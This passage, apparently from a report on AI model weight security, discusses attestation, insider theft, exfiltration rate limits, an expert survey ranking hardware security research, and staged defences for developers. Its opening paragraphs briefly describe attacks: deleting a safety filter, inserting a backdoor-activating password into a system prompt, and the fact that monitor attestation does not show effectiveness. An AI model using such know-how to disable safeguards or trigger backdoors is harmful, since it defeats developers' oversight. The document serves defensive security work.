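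Removing a safety filter is harder to detect because the filter may be separate from the model. It could be a second program that screens answers, or an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation. Deleting either leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. An attacker could also add text to the system prompt, such as the password that activates a backdoor. The attested measurement therefore has to cover the filter, its settings and the system prompt, and the developer has to publish a new reference value whenever any of them changes.

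Developers can measure a monitor for AI control in the same way. The evidence would show that the monitor was in place when the machine started, but not whether it is effective.

An insider who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so integrity checks don't detect the theft. RAND's main defences are to reduce the number of people with access and to make them work through software that can run the model but not export it. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights can't be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

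The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave takes advantage of the model's size. If a model fills 1 terabyte and the hardware allows out only 1 megabyte a second, copying it takes

10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

even if the thief uses the whole connection. Security staff would have that long to notice. The experts disagreed about this too, and some doubted that a limit could be effective without seriously hindering legitimate use.

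Key release adds the most protection on machines that only run a finished model. But RAND's list of five places where developers have to protect weights includes training and research. Researchers need to change and examine weights in ways that a sealed program for answering questions would not allow. An insider on the research side could therefore find a less protected copy, however well the laboratory protects its public service.

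### How experts ranked the hardware measures

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in *Expert Survey* which kinds of technical work on AI reliability and security deserve more money. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated areas they knew about from a list of 105.

Raters scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions by multiplying their average scores.

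| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Weight security and key management | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 48 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 49 | 3.57 | 3.50 |
| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 61 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

Tests for dangerous abilities and work on systems with several AI agents took most of the top ten places. Confidential computing would have tied for seventh on importance alone, but it ranked lower because participants doubted that $10 million would achieve much. For confidential computing, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years.

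The ranking is only a rough guide. Four to seven people rated each area in the table, so one different answer could move an area several places. Most participants who described their background were specialists in machine learning or computer science, and they may have known less about hardware. The survey also closed before researchers showed that a device costing under $1,000 could extract attestation keys from current servers. Knowing this, participants might have rated tamper-proofing as more important or had less confidence in confidential computing.

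### Where to start

At the lowest security level, RAND recommends that a small developer start with established cloud companies and security products, because a small team that writes its own tools is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. Modern cloud servers already have a root of trust. The developer should then require a second proof of identity at login, keep model weights off laptops, store encryption keys in a key-management system, and vet its data suppliers and software packages.

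Developers can start signing models early because the tools are free and need no special hardware. CoSAI describes three stages. The developer first signs each model, then links the signatures of models derived from one another, and finally adds structured records of training and testing that other companies' software can check automatically. A small company that adapts public models benefits immediately if it also verifies the signatures on the models it downloads.

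RAND's 2026 guide includes confidential computing in the baseline, while its 2024 report reserves it for defence against states. It probably makes sense for a small developer to add it when it first runs its private weights or processes customers' data on somebody else's machine. Once a developer publishes its weights, hiding them is pointless, but users still need signatures to detect altered copies.

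A frontier laboratory has to go much further. RAND generally advises completing one level before spending heavily on the next. The laboratory would first deal with insiders and outside criminals by reducing access to the weights, hardening the software that uses them and hiring skilled outsiders to test the system by attacking it. Confidential computing and hardware limits would follow at SL4, and isolated networks at SL5. But a laboratory that needs several levels within a few years should start the slowest work immediately, which could include redesigning its data centres.

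That order is designed to prevent theft. Banerjee and Aarne call for investment in all four of their approaches at the same time to prevent corruption as well. A laboratory can wait for better hardware before moving a finished model into a trusted execution environment, but it has to record the origin of its data and sign its checkpoints during training, because it can't produce reliable evidence of those steps afterwards.
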